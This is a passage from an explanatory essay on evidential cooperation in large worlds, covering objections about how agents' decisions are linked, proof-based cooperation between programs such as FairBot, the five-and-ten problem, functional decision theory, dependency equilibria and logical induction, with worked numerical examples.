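2. The origin that links their decisions probably also has a large influence on what they value.
3. So if Alix is linked to Alice, this is strong evidence that Alix's values are not those of a randomly picked superrational agent.

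He compares this with biology. Two animals that look and behave exactly alike are usually related. Unrelated species sometimes converge on the same form, but less often, and Buhler thinks meeting all his conditions by convergence would be rarer still. He then imagines Alice, after lunch, playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against two opponents. One is Alice before lunch, and the other is a randomly chosen superrational agent from somewhere in the universe who shares no origin with her. Her earlier self is surely more likely to be linked to her, and Buhler thinks anyone who agrees has accepted his first premise.

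That doesn't follow. The lunch case compares how likely two particular opponents are to be linked to Alice, while the premise is about which kind of agent makes up most of those linked to her, which also depends on how many agents of each kind there are. Suppose an agent with Alice's background has a 50% chance of being linked to her, a stranger has a one in a million chance, and there are a billion strangers for every agent with her background. Linked strangers then outnumber linked agents with her background by 2,000 to 1 on average. If a stranger's chance is instead one in a trillion, linked agents with her background outnumber linked strangers by 500 to 1, and Buhler is right. Anyone would pick the earlier Alice in both cases, so that choice can't show whether the premise is true.

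The comparison with biology is also weaker than it looks, because animals on Earth resemble each other largely through shared ancestry, and agents in causally disconnected parts of the universe share no ancestors with Alice. If one of them has her genes and upbringing, similar conditions produced a similar person twice. To apply to ECL, the first premise therefore has to be about agents with the same *kind* of origin. This change doesn't weaken the second premise, since a similar history would tend to produce similar values even without shared ancestry. But the biological record no longer supports the first premise, because shared ancestry can't explain why close resemblances between these agents should be the common ones.

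Even if both premises are true, they show only that the agents linked to Alice are an unrepresentative sample, not that they share her values. People with much the same genes, culture and schooling disagree about animals, art, equality and the importance of the distant future. Agents with a shared origin could likewise differ enough to have reason to trade.

Buhler considers a weaker assumption that would let Alice set aside the agents who share her values. She might suppose that the linked agents who *don't* share them are a fair sample of everyone else, and then estimate how many there are. He thinks this is no better, because an agent with different values must still have followed one of the few paths that lead to being linked with Alice, and it would be very surprising if all other value systems were equally likely to lie on those paths. He concedes that this objection relies on intuition,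 but it seems right, and it counts against simply adopting the average values of superrational agents.

### How easily the link breaks

Buhler's most distinctive claim is that links between decisions are fragile. He says that even the most rational human forms beliefs in a messy and unstable way. When Alice hears something that ought to change her mind, how far she changes it may depend on her mood, on the status, appearance or voice of the person who tells her, or on her relationship with that person. If two versions of Alice with almost everything in common hear the same fact on different days from different people, they may end up with beliefs that aren't linked.

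In an appendix to the 2023 essay, he describes how he would approach a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. On an ambitious day, he starts out nearly certain that the players aren't linked, works out the conditions for a link and looks for evidence that they hold. He then updates, calculates the best choice given the payoffs, and makes it. He might easily have settled on different conditions, since conversations with one colleague, Sylvester Kollin, strongly influenced them. He has no definite rule for how far to update, and his mood could affect how far he does. On a less ambitious day, he would decide that a link is too improbable to be worth investigating, and defect. So he might not be linked even to a slightly different past or future version of himself.

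The example shows that he might cooperate on one day and defect on another. This lowers the rate of agreement between his two selves, but d can stay above zero even when they disagree fairly often. Suppose Alice has a settled leaning either toward paying in the $1-for-$3 game or against it, and considers the two equally likely. On any given day, there is a 20% chance that her mood reverses her choice. Two versions of her on different days then make the same choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. The chance that the other version pays is 68% if she pays and 32% if she keeps her dollar, so her d is 0.36, just enough to make paying worthwhile. If moods reversed 30% of her choices, her d would be 0.16, and she should keep the dollar.

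In the most severe version of Buhler's picture, a single relevant difference between strangers destroys the link completely. If ten details must match and each independently has a 90% chance of matching, the link survives with probability 0.35. With fifty details, the probability is 0.005, which is too low to matter in the $1-for-$3 game but five times what Lewis's prisoners need. How many details matter depends partly on how long the reasoning is. Buhler's ambitious procedure has many steps, each of which could turn out differently. A short argument for cooperating gives two people fewer places to diverge, so agents who rely on it may be more robustly linked than those who deliberate as Buhler does.

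Fragility also affects ECL differently than common origin does. The worry about common origin is that it might give Alice much more influence over agents who share her values than over others. But accidents like her mood, or the voice of the person who told her about ECL, seem to have little to do with what she values. They should weaken her influence over both groups, perhaps by about the same factor.

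In the earlier example with a million other agents on each side, cooperating was worthwhile when Alice's d was 0.01 for the other side and 0.02 for her own. If both values are 100 times smaller, the gain is 300 units and the loss is 201, so she should still cooperate. The one unit that she gives up herself cancels the advantage only when both values are 10,000 times smaller than in that example. Buhler concedes in a footnote that the gains from trade might stay large if very many agents are linked, but this doesn't hold if nearly all of those agents share Alice's values.

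### Correlation among agents with the same values

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, claims that there is such an imbalance. In the abstract of *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, he says there is "a key reason to be skeptical" that ECL can guide action, at least for humans and early AIs, and probably for advanced superintelligences too. He also mentions a model of decision-making there, which he sketches toward the end of the post. On this model, agents should plausibly be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't.

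The center's website dates the post to December 2025, but it is older. Buhler cites it as written in 2023 and published in 2024, and considers it a better statement of the case he makes in his own essay. In a note on the forum LessWrong, DiGiovanni said he wrote it "a while back" and that it "basically holds up", subject to the disclaimers at the top.

His claim about values is more damaging to ECL than the claim that influence is generally weak. In the same example, cooperating became a bad mistake when Alice's d was 0.5 for agents who share her values but still 0.01 for those who don't.

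But some deals can still be worthwhile despite a strong imbalance. How much influence Alice needs over the other side depends on how much more good agents can do for each other's values than for their own. Suppose every cooperator can provide 100 units instead of 3 while giving up 1, as Oesterheld's agent who cares only about suffering could. At Alice's d of 0.01, her gain is then 1,000,000 units, about twice her loss of 500,001, even though she has fifty times as much influence over each agent on her own side. She would break even if each cooperator provided slightly more than 50 units, and Finnveden's formula gives the break-even point for other cases. The imbalance DiGiovanni describes as "much more correlated" could therefore rule out bargains with small gains but not those with very large ones. Without a figure for the imbalance, we can't tell which bargains would survive.

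### Not knowing whom one influences

Buhler's practical conclusion depends more on whether Alice can tell for which agents d is large than on whether d is small. He thinks ECL should change her plans only if some of the agents linked to her have different values, she can find out what those values are and how common they are, and she knows a way to promote the resulting compromise that works better than pursuing her own goals. He concentrates on the second condition. Alice can't trade with agents if she doesn't know what they want, even if she has a great deal of influence over them.

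A change to the $1-for-$3 game separates the two problems. Suppose each player who pays must address the $3 to one of several accounts without knowing which one belongs to the other player, and a misaddressed gift is lost. Let a be the chance that Bob's gift reaches Alice if he sends one, and assume it is the same whatever she does. The advantage of paying is now $3 × a × d − $1. If d is 0.9 but a is only 0.3, Alice expects to lose 19 cents by paying. If d is 0.4 and a is 0.9, she expects to gain 8 cents. If a is below 1/3, paying is a mistake even against an exact copy.

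Alice's own aim doesn't enter the formula because she benefits only from Bob's. But if they are alike, her difficulty in working out what he wants is evidence that he has the same difficulty with her. Having many counterparts doesn't remove this risk. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Nguyen and Aldred's FAQ points out that correlated agents will tend to be biased in the same directions. If Alice misjudges what distant agents value, those who reason as she does have probably made similar mistakes, which won't average out even across a billion agents.

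Buhler thinks a is very low. There are many more ways to promote something irrelevant than to promote the right thing, so someone who goes out of her way to help values she has merely guessed at will probably be exploited. If Alice tried to trace every path by which an agent could come to be linked with her, and to predict the values found along each one, Buhler says she would need extraordinarily accurate and computationally demanding simulations to keep track of all the small accidents, and the answer would apply only to her. He recommends that she assume ECL makes no difference to her plans until she has solid evidence that it does. He quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who similarly suspects that efforts to influence agents across the multiverse will look misguided in hindsight, even if the decision theory behind them turns out to be right.

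Alice's position may be better than this, because she needn't identify each agent's values if she can do something that most of them would welcome. Buhler allows that she could follow rules of thumb for cooperation instead of an exact compromise, but he thinks she would have to derive even those from knowledge of what the agents value and in what proportions. A deal is also possible in principle when the parties are uncertain what the others want. Treutlein models ECL as a bargaining problem with incomplete information, in which the players must settle on a compromise while unsure of one another's values and circumstances. But his model needs beliefs about those values as inputs, and Buhler objects that Alice has no good way to form them.

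Buhler's own arguments can help a decision-maker predict the values of the agents she influences. If shared origins explain most links, these agents are mostly people with backgrounds like hers, and she can learn what they care about from the people around her. Many of them will disagree with her in familiar ways. If the links instead depend on accidents of mood and wording, she has less reason to expect that the agents who remain linked to her all share her values. Buhler concludes that the decision-maker's counterparts either roughly share her values or have values she can hardly predict, but this overlooks people who resemble her and differ in ways she already understands.

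His starting assumption also needs more support, because not knowing a is different from knowing that it is low. If Alice thinks a is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, and that its value has no bearing on d, she should use the average of 0.5. Paying is then worthwhile if d is above 2/3. She might object that any such average is arbitrary and that she shouldn't act on it. But the same objection applies to a lot of other work meant to affect the distant future. When he finally posted the essay, Buhler was amused that in 2023 he had still been keen on other speculative projects backed by "seemingly arbitrary" best guesses. To justify ignoring ECL and keeping her original plan, Alice needs some reason to think that her guesses about distant agents are worse than the guesses that plan depends on.

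## Deriving the conditionals from proof, logical dependence or equilibrium

Most of the estimates so far depend on a guessed number, such as the chance that a stranger shares Alice's way of reasoning. Alice wouldn't need to guess if she could derive the conditionals. She might be able to deduce from logic alone what Bob does if she cooperates, or to show that only one set of beliefs makes sense for two rational players. Logicians, decision theorists and game theorists have all obtained results of this kind, but each result depends on something that Alice lacks when Bob is far away.

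### Programs that read each other's code

The cleanest results are about computer programs. Suppose two programs play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and each receives the other's source code before it moves. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes CliqueBot, a simple program that cooperates if and only if the other's code is identical to its own. No opponent can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates. But if two programmers write CliqueBot in slightly different ways, their programs will defect against each other. Simulation doesn't solve this problem, because if each program runs the other to see what it will do, neither ever finishes.

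Barasz and colleagues propose a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. (Statements about what a program outputs can be translated into arithmetic, so the axioms can settle many of them.) As long as the axioms prove nothing false, no opponent can exploit FairBot. But it isn't obvious what two FairBots will do when they meet, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with this rule.

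By Löb's theorem (1955), if the axioms prove □A → A, where □A means "the axioms prove A", then they also prove A. The axioms can therefore prove □A → A only for statements they can prove anyway, even though accepting it for every A only amounts to trusting the axioms.

Now let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". The argument runs as follows:

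1. The axioms prove □B → A and □A → B, because this is how the two programs work.
2. They therefore prove that if A and B are both provable, both are true.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. The axioms therefore prove □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, they prove "A and B". Each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result. The proof doesn't assume that the programs are identical, so it also works for FairBots written in different programming languages. A real program can't search forever, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the result to FairBots that check proofs only up to a certain length. Both defect if the limit is too low to complete any proof, and cooperate once it is high enough. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports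 that Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this kind of cooperation by machine.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it would score higher by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this by requiring a further proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. In effect, PrudentBot checks both terms of d. If someone is choosing whether to enter PrudentBot or the program that always defects against a FairBot, her d is 1, because the FairBot cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Against a program that always cooperates, her d would be 0, and PrudentBot defects.

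These results depend on the programs' rules, and similarity alone would not produce them. Suppose each of two programs cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Both will defect, even though their rule looks kinder than FairBot's and they are as alike as two FairBots. The argument above applies with "defects" in place of "cooperates", so each can prove that the other defects.

Barasz and colleagues present access to source code as a stronger assumption than similarity. They describe Hofstadter's claim that similar minds are enough as controversial, and assume instead that each agent can predict the other to some extent. Finnveden's "no prediction" condition excludes this kind of influence. Alice and a distant stranger don't have copies of each other's code. She might suspect that some distant agents behave like FairBots toward anyone whose code they know, but she would have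 to estimate, without help from Löb's theorem, how many there are and how they could know hers.

### The five-and-ten problem

Even complete knowledge of the code may not give an agent the conditionals she needs. The argument for two FairBots shows that both cooperate, but Alice's d also depends on what Bob does if she defects. If she can prove that she will cooperate, she has to reason about an action she knows she won't take. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show how badly an agent can go wrong when reasoning about such actions.

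In their example, an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants only money. It knows its own source code and the code of its environment, which simply pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y", where x is greater than y. If it finds such a proof, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect the search to fail, but let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0":

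1. Suppose P is provable. With enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well. In logic, "if X then Y" counts as true whenever X is false.
4. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

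Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved a sentence that is true only because the agent rejects the $10. It has made no logical mistake, and it wouldn't do better by thinking for longer.

The same thing can happen in a twin prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual cooperation pays $3 each, mutual defection pays $1 each, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Alice is a program that defects if it can prove that defecting pays more than cooperating, and cooperates otherwise. Take the sentence "if Alice defects she gets $1, and if she cooperates she gets nothing". If this is provable, she and her copy both defect, so she gets $1, and the part about cooperating is true because she doesn't cooperate. By Löb's theorem the sentence is provable, so Alice defects against an exact copy of herself. She can also prove that she gets $3 if she cooperates,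 since her copy does whatever she does. Both conditionals about cooperating are true, but neither helps her choose.

The LessWrong forum post *question issue with the 5 10 problem* objects that "the agent proves P" is ambiguous. It may mean that P has a proof in the agent's theory, or that the agent's own search finds one, and only the search determines what the agent does. The objection is fair for an agent that stops searching early, because step 1 then fails, but Demski and Garrabrant specify that the search is long enough. They also admit to cheating slightly by making $10 the default and $5 the response to a proof. If an agent acted on whichever such proof it found first, its choice would depend on the order in which it searched. An agent whose choice depends on its time limit or search order isn't choosing by what the acts would bring about.

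Ordinary conditional probabilities have a related problem. If Alice is certain that she will cooperate, the probability that Bob cooperates given that she defects is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. How serious this problem is for EDT depends on how much agents know about their own choices before making them, which a later section discusses.

### Functional decision theory

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) try to get the right conditionals by changing what the agent supposes. Under **functional decision theory** (FDT), an agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. If her twin computes the same function, she supposes that the twin's choice changes along with hers, so she cooperates.

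Yudkowsky and Soares give an example close to Hofstadter's long division. Two calculators of different designs, on opposite sides of the globe, both compute 6288 + 1048 and display 7336. In their terms, the two displays "subjunctively depend" on the same function. The calculators needn't share a history. If they were on different sides of the universe, we might suspect that humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two species could discover the same decision theory in the same way.

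Subjunctive dependence is narrower than correlation. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, painting the first one green wouldn't change the second. An FDT agent ignores coincidences like this and correlations that come only from a shared cause such as a gene. It would therefore ignore Alice's estimate of 1/3 from Laplace's rule, which treated her and Bob as two draws from an unknown population, unless a shared computation made their choices correlate.

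To apply the theory, an agent needs a probability distribution and a graph showing which facts depend on which others. One variable in the graph stands for the output of her decision function. She sets this variable to each possible output in turn, recalculates everything that depends on it, and chooses the output with the highest expected utility. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the probability that the opaque box is full is 0.99 if her function outputs "take one box" and 0.01 if it outputs "take both". The expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000, so she takes one box. The difference between the two probabilities, 0.98, plays the same role as d in EDT.

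This example shows that FDT can handle an imperfect link if the imperfection is an error rate on top of a shared function. It can handle the mixture model the same way, and the difference is again q.

Bob's choice is much harder to work out if his function is similar to Alice's but not the same. Suppose that 6288 + 1048 were 7337 instead of 7336. Then 6288 + 1049 would be 7338 if we keep the rule that adding one more raises the total by one, but 7337 if we leave every other sum alone. Arithmetic doesn't favor either answer, because anything follows from a false statement of arithmetic. Alice has the same problem if her function in fact outputs "defect" and she asks what Bob's slightly different function would output if hers output "cooperate".

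The problem arises even if Alice and Bob both follow FDT. The variable Alice sets is the output of FDT *given her own world-model and observations*. If Bob's beliefs differ a little, his choice is the output of the same theory for a different input, so it has its own variable. The graph has to specify whether and how the two variables are connected.

Suppose that Alice and Bob's reasoning shares one step, a judgment about whether cooperation is worthwhile. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that this judgment is favorable. If it is, each of them makes a private check, which independently has an 80% chance of confirming the decision to cooperate. Each defects if the shared judgment is unfavorable or their own check fails to confirm it. The table compares three ways for Alice to work out how much her choice matters.

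| What Alice supposes | Bob cooperates, in the cooperative case | Bob cooperates, in the other case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the final output of her own reasoning changes | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| The shared judgment changes | 80% | 0% | 0.80 |
| She learns what she does, as in EDT | 80% | 13% | 0.67 |

Under FDT, Alice sets the output of her own decision function. She has no influence on Bob if she counts her private check as part of that function and the graph has no other link to him, but a great deal if she identifies the function with the shared judgment. Logic doesn't determine where her function begins and ends. EDT gives a definite answer of 0.67, but only because the example supplies all the probabilities.

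Yudkowsky and Soares require the graph as an input, and say that it isn't clear how to construct one, or even whether anyone can do so satisfactorily with existing methods for causal graphs. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory". They also mention an evidential version of FDT, in which the agent would condition on a statement about her function's output, but nobody has a formal definition of conditional probability that works for false logical statements. Later researchers have tried to have agents learn such conditionals from experience.

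Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though that may well be contradictory. This is encouraging for an agent who hasn't yet worked out what she will do, because she is uncertain about a logical fact in much the same way. But mathematicians have proofs connecting their conjectures to other statements, and Alice has no comparable proofs connecting her way of deciding to a stranger's unless the two are the same.

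### Beliefs in equilibrium

Game theorists usually predict what players will do by finding combinations of acts and beliefs that fit together. In a **Nash equilibrium**, each player's strategy is best given the strategies of the others, which she takes as fixed. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, keeps the requirement that acts and beliefs fit together, but lets each player's act be evidence about the other's. If this requirement allowed only one set of beliefs, it would determine d.

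A **dependency equilibrium** is a probability distribution over the players' joint acts in which every act with positive probability maximizes its player's expected utility conditional on that act. Spohn interprets the probabilities as beliefs, not as deliberate randomization. Given those beliefs, each player does only what EDT recommends.

Probabilities conditional on an act are undefined if the act has probability zero, so Spohn's official definition uses a limit. It uses a sequence of distributions that converges to the equilibrium, each giving every combination of acts a positive probability. The players compare the limits of the conditional expected utilities.

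In Spohn's version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. To show that mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium, take a small number e and the following probabilities:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 1 − e − 2e² | e² |
| Alice defects | e² | e |

As e goes to zero, mutual cooperation becomes certain. But if Alice does defect, Bob is far more likely to defect too than to cooperate, because e² shrinks much faster than e. At e = 0.01, the probability that Bob cooperates is about 99.99% if Alice cooperates and 1% if she defects. In the limit these become 100% and 0%, so d is 1. Cooperating is then worth 2 to Alice, and defecting is worth 1. The same holds for Bob, so both cooperate.

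Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium. Suppose each player cooperates with probability e, independently of the other. Bob then cooperates with probability e whatever Alice does, so her d is 0. Her expected payoff is 2e if she cooperates and 1 + 2e if she defects, so she defects. As e goes to zero, mutual defection becomes certain. Spohn notes that every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium.

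So the same game allows any d from 0 to 1. With these payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so the threshold is 0.5. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium for any limiting d from 0.5 to 1, and mutual defection is one for any limiting d from 0 to 0.5. If both acts have a positive probability, they must be equally good, so d has to be exactly 0.5. Even that doesn't determine how often the players cooperate. In one family of equilibria that Spohn describes, each player cooperates with probability x, for any x from 0 to 1. The probability that one player cooperates is then (1 + x)/2 if the other cooperates and x/2 if the other defects.

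Spohn's condition therefore requires players to act consistently with their d, but it doesn't specify which d they should have. The same freedom exists in other games. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) describes a large gap in dimension between Nash and dependency equilibria. A typical game has only a few isolated Nash equilibria, while its dependency equilibria can form curves or surfaces.

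One could narrow them down by selecting the best equilibrium. Spohn considers the most interesting equilibria to be those that no other equilibrium improves on for everyone, and in his prisoner's dilemma mutual cooperation is at least as good for both players as any other equilibrium. But selecting it still leaves d anywhere from 0.5 to 1 and gives Alice no reason to believe that she is in this equilibrium. Her cooperation isn't strong evidence of Bob's just because she would be better off if it were. She might argue that all rational players will expect the best equilibrium, but then she needs to know that Bob finds the same argument convincing, which was also the weak step in Hofstadter's argument.

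### What could link the players

Spohn had the idea of dependency equilibria 24 years before the 2007 paper but put it aside because he doubted that it made sense. If Alice's act depends on Bob's and Bob's depends on hers, they seem to be in a causal loop. He answers that the dependence can come from a common cause of the situations in which they decide. He adds that players are free to break this "entanglement", in which case they defect, or to maintain it and cooperate. A later paper by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, also titled *Dependency Equilibria*, still assumes that the players' choices are causally independent and drops only the assumption that they are probabilistically independent.

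This shows that such beliefs are coherent, but players still need a reason to hold them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which deals with learning agents, obtains Spohn's equilibria by adding a correlation device that sends the players related signals. Agents in causally disconnected parts of the universe have no such device. Treutlein notes that they also have no past interactions to serve as a common cause. He attributes the link between them to the similarity of their decision algorithms and situations, which one could regard as either a logical dependency or an abstract kind of common cause.

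Treutlein adapts dependency equilibria to ECL by adding uncertainty about what the other agents want and what they can do. He also extends a theorem that Spohn had proved for two players. It shows that a compromise is a dependency equilibrium if it tells every agent exactly what to do and leaves each of them at least as well off, in expectation, as they would be in some Nash equilibrium. The proof relies on a convenient set of beliefs, under which everyone almost certainly follows the compromise, but if any one agent departs from it, the others play the Nash equilibrium. No agent can then expect to do better by departing.

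In a prisoner's dilemma, these beliefs are equivalent to a d of 1. The theorem shows that a compromise can be stable among agents who believe they are linked this strongly, which is useful to know if one suspects that ECL is incoherent. It doesn't show that they should believe this. Treutlein points out that the concept does little to narrow down the possible equilibria. He also considers it too restrictive to assume that all players share the same beliefs about one another unless something aligns those beliefs, such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation. He proves that only Nash equilibria remain if the players' acts are independent throughout the limiting sequence. In the simplest version of his model, each agent then pursues only her own values.

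One of Treutlein's examples does yield a definite requirement. There are two equally common types of agent, and each agent can produce either 2 units of value for everyone or 3 units for her own type and nothing for the other. Treutlein assumes that agents of the same type always act alike. If Alice has only one counterpart, compromise can't be an equilibrium, because even if both types are perfectly linked, she expects 4 units from compromising and 4.5 from serving her own type. With ten counterparts, the figures are 22 and 18, so compromise is possible. But the figure of 22 assumes that her d for the other type is 1. She breaks even at a d of 0.6, and the model doesn't determine whether her d is that high.

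Treutlein also considers partial similarity directly. He divides agents into cooperators, who share a decision procedure or have equivalent ones, and everyone else, whose choices he treats as independent of theirs, though he doesn't think this is entirely realistic. A cooperator who is unsure how similar another agent is to her can assign a probability to that agent being a cooperator too. This probability corresponds to q in the mixture model and reduces the weight of each type in her calculation. Treutlein allows that she may assign a higher probability to agents who share her values.

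In the earlier example with a million agents on each side, this kind of imbalance made cooperating a mistake. Treutlein's model takes these probabilities as inputs, so Alice still has to estimate them.

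## The view that there is no correct value

Martín Soto, who writes about acausal trade, argues that a degree of influence, unlike the length of a river, has no correct value that would make an estimate too high or too low. In his view, two agents could be equally good at mathematics and still disagree about how far one choice is evidence of another, without either being mistaken.

He begins with a prisoner's dilemma between two programs, Alice and Bob, that have each other's source code. They are about equally complex, so neither can easily work out what the other will do before it has to move, and Alice has to rely on clues. For example, Bob seems to defect whenever he hits an error, so she thinks he is slightly more likely to defect, although she doesn't know how often errors occur. She may also notice that the two programs have a similar structure, or learn that the same training method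 produced both. Either discovery makes her more confident that they will do the same thing, which raises her d, but doesn't tell her whether either of them will cooperate.

All of Alice's uncertainty here is logical. Believing in a link means giving a high probability to "both cooperate" and "both defect" and a low one to the two mixed outcomes. If she worked out what both programs output, she would be certain of one of the four outcomes, and there would be no link left to measure. Soto denies that the link has a true strength beyond these credences.

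Soto contrasts this with questions about physics. To work out what would have happened if a quantum coin had landed the other way, we can in principle start from that outcome and calculate the rest. But suppose we ask whether Fermat's Last Theorem would be true if the second digit of π were a 9. Changing the digit also changes the arithmetic we would need to calculate the answer. Someone who has seen a proof that a 9 there would refute the theorem will say no, and someone who hasn't may say 50%. Their answers depend on how much mathematics they hold fixed, and Soto sees nothing that determines the right amount. Alice's question about Bob has the same difficulty, as it did under functional decision theory.

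### The forecast that nobody checks

In another of Soto's examples, two agents form a coalition and must decide together whether to do act a. They want a third agent, C, to do act c, and they disagree about how much evidence their doing a would be that C does c. He says researchers on acausal trade have often been in this position. They wonder, for instance, whether humans should spend a few resources on paperclips, as evidence that a distant AI that wants paperclips will spend a few on human happiness.

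We can call the members of the coalition Ann and Ben. Ann's figures come from Soto's example. Soto says only that the other member thinks the link is very weak, so we will assume that Ben gives c the same probability whatever the coalition does. The last row is for a case where a costs the coalition $1 and c is worth $3 to it.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of c if the coalition does a | 0.9 | 0.9 |
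| Probability of c if it doesn't | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| d | 0.6 | 0 |
| Expected gain from a | +$0.80 | −$1.00 |

Suppose they take Ann's advice and do a. Ann and Ben both forecast c at 90% in that case, so any scoring rule gives them the same score, whatever C does. Their forecasts differ only for the case in which Ben's advice is taken, which didn't arise. If they had taken Ben's advice and then found out what C did, they would have learned something, because c is three times as probable on Ben's forecast as on Ann's, and not-c is seven times as probable on Ann's as on Ben's.

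So when the coalition follows Ann's advice, it avoids the only observation that could count against her. A skeptic's forecast can go untested in the same way. If Ben had put c at 30% whether or not the coalition does a, he and Ann would have agreed about what happens without a. The coalition could then follow his advice forever and never find out that C does c 90% of the time when the coalition does a. And if C lives in another part of the universe, nobody observes its choice whatever the coalition does, so neither of Ann's forecasts is ever scored.

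### A market of heuristics

Soto thinks that agents can at best learn such conditionals by trial and error, and he models this learning as logical induction. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities as it computes for longer. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about mathematical facts, because it requires an ideal reasoner to be certain of every theorem, and so to know already whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7.

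The algorithm works like a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the algorithm's probability for the statement. The traders are programs that run reasonably fast, each with its own betting strategy. A strategy can use the prices without representing what the statements mean. If the shares for a statement and its negation together cost much less than $1, a trader can buy both and be sure of a profit. A slow theorem prover settles one statement after another as trading goes on.

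The prices meet Garrabrant and colleagues' criterion if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Traders that have found a real pattern tend to make money and move the prices, so the prices often reflect the pattern long before the theorem prover confirms it. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, for example, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" settles at about 10 cents. In effect, the algorithm is a large collection of rules of thumb that gain or lose influence depending on how well they predict mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend it for practical use, but Soto thinks mathematicians learn in much the same way.

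The prices also give conditional probabilities, such as the probability that Bob cooperates given that Alice does. A trader can bet on this with a contract that refunds the stake if Alice defects, so a trader can be badly wrong without losing money.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) demonstrates this with a version of the five-and-ten problem. In each round, an agent takes either a 5, which pays 0.5, or a 10, which pays 1. It chooses whichever has the higher expected payoff according to the market. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that the 5 pays 0.5 and the 10 pays nothing. The agent takes the 5. The trader was right about the 5, and the market refunds the trader's bet on the 10, so the trader has lost nothing and can do the same in the next round. The market meets the criterion, and in the long run the agent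 always takes the 5.

Sam Eisenstat pointed out in a comment that this particular agent can prove what the 10 pays, so it will choose correctly if the market is consistent and gives probability 1 to whatever the theorem prover has established. He sees the example as illustrating a difficulty that arises when an agent can't prove what its acts lead to. Alice is in that position with Bob. The rich trader is also a worst case, which researchers use because these markets are hard to analyze precisely.

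Garrabrant and colleagues think the market probably assigns reasonable probabilities to what would follow from a false statement until the theorem prover refutes that statement, but they can't guarantee this. Soto argues more generally that an agent's probabilities have to fit the mathematical facts, while the rules of thumb that produce them can vary. Two agents may agree closely on everything either can check and still give different answers about a condition that never comes true.

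### A missed agreement

Soto describes how this could stop two agents from cooperating. Alice is considering a commitment that she thinks Bob might welcome. From her experience with other programs, she takes some features of his code as signs that he would react badly rather than reciprocate, so she doesn't commit. Bob has concluded that he would reciprocate if she committed, but he sees that she hasn't, and they fail to cooperate. Both forecasts were about what would happen if Alice committed, so nothing that happened contradicts either of them. The same thing could happen a thousand times without giving Alice or Bob a reason to change how they make their forecasts.

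Alice would simply be wrong about Bob if he were going to learn of the commitment from a message, because anyone with his code could run it on the message and see what it does. For Soto's purposes, though, Bob has to learn of the commitment by working out what Alice's program does. Her program doesn't make the commitment, so there is no second input to run his code on, and the only question left is what Bob would do if a piece of mathematics had come out differently. Influence through similarity has the same structure, because when Alice asks what a distant stranger does if she cooperates, there is no message to him that she could test on a copy of his code.

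Talking may not help Alice and Bob. Suppose Alice tells Bob, "If you say coconut, I will cooperate." Bob learns that her program prints this sentence, but he still has to judge what it will do if he says "coconut", and he may judge this differently than she does. Soto thinks humans get around the problem because their brains are similar and because they learned language together, under pressure to coordinate. Two programs that adopt a proof-based rule like FairBot's can also be sure of cooperating, but each must first judge what will happen if it adopts the rule.

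### Pooling opinions and merging methods

Ann and Ben could pool their opinions, but they would then have to agree on the weights and the formula, because d depends on both. A simple average gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and a d of 0.3, just below the 1/3 that they need. If they give Ann's opinion a weight of 60%, d is 0.36 and they should do a. If they instead take the geometric mean of their odds with equal weights, which is another standard way to combine probabilities, d is about 0.24. If c were worth $4 instead of $3, they should do a if they use the simple average but not if they use the geometric mean.

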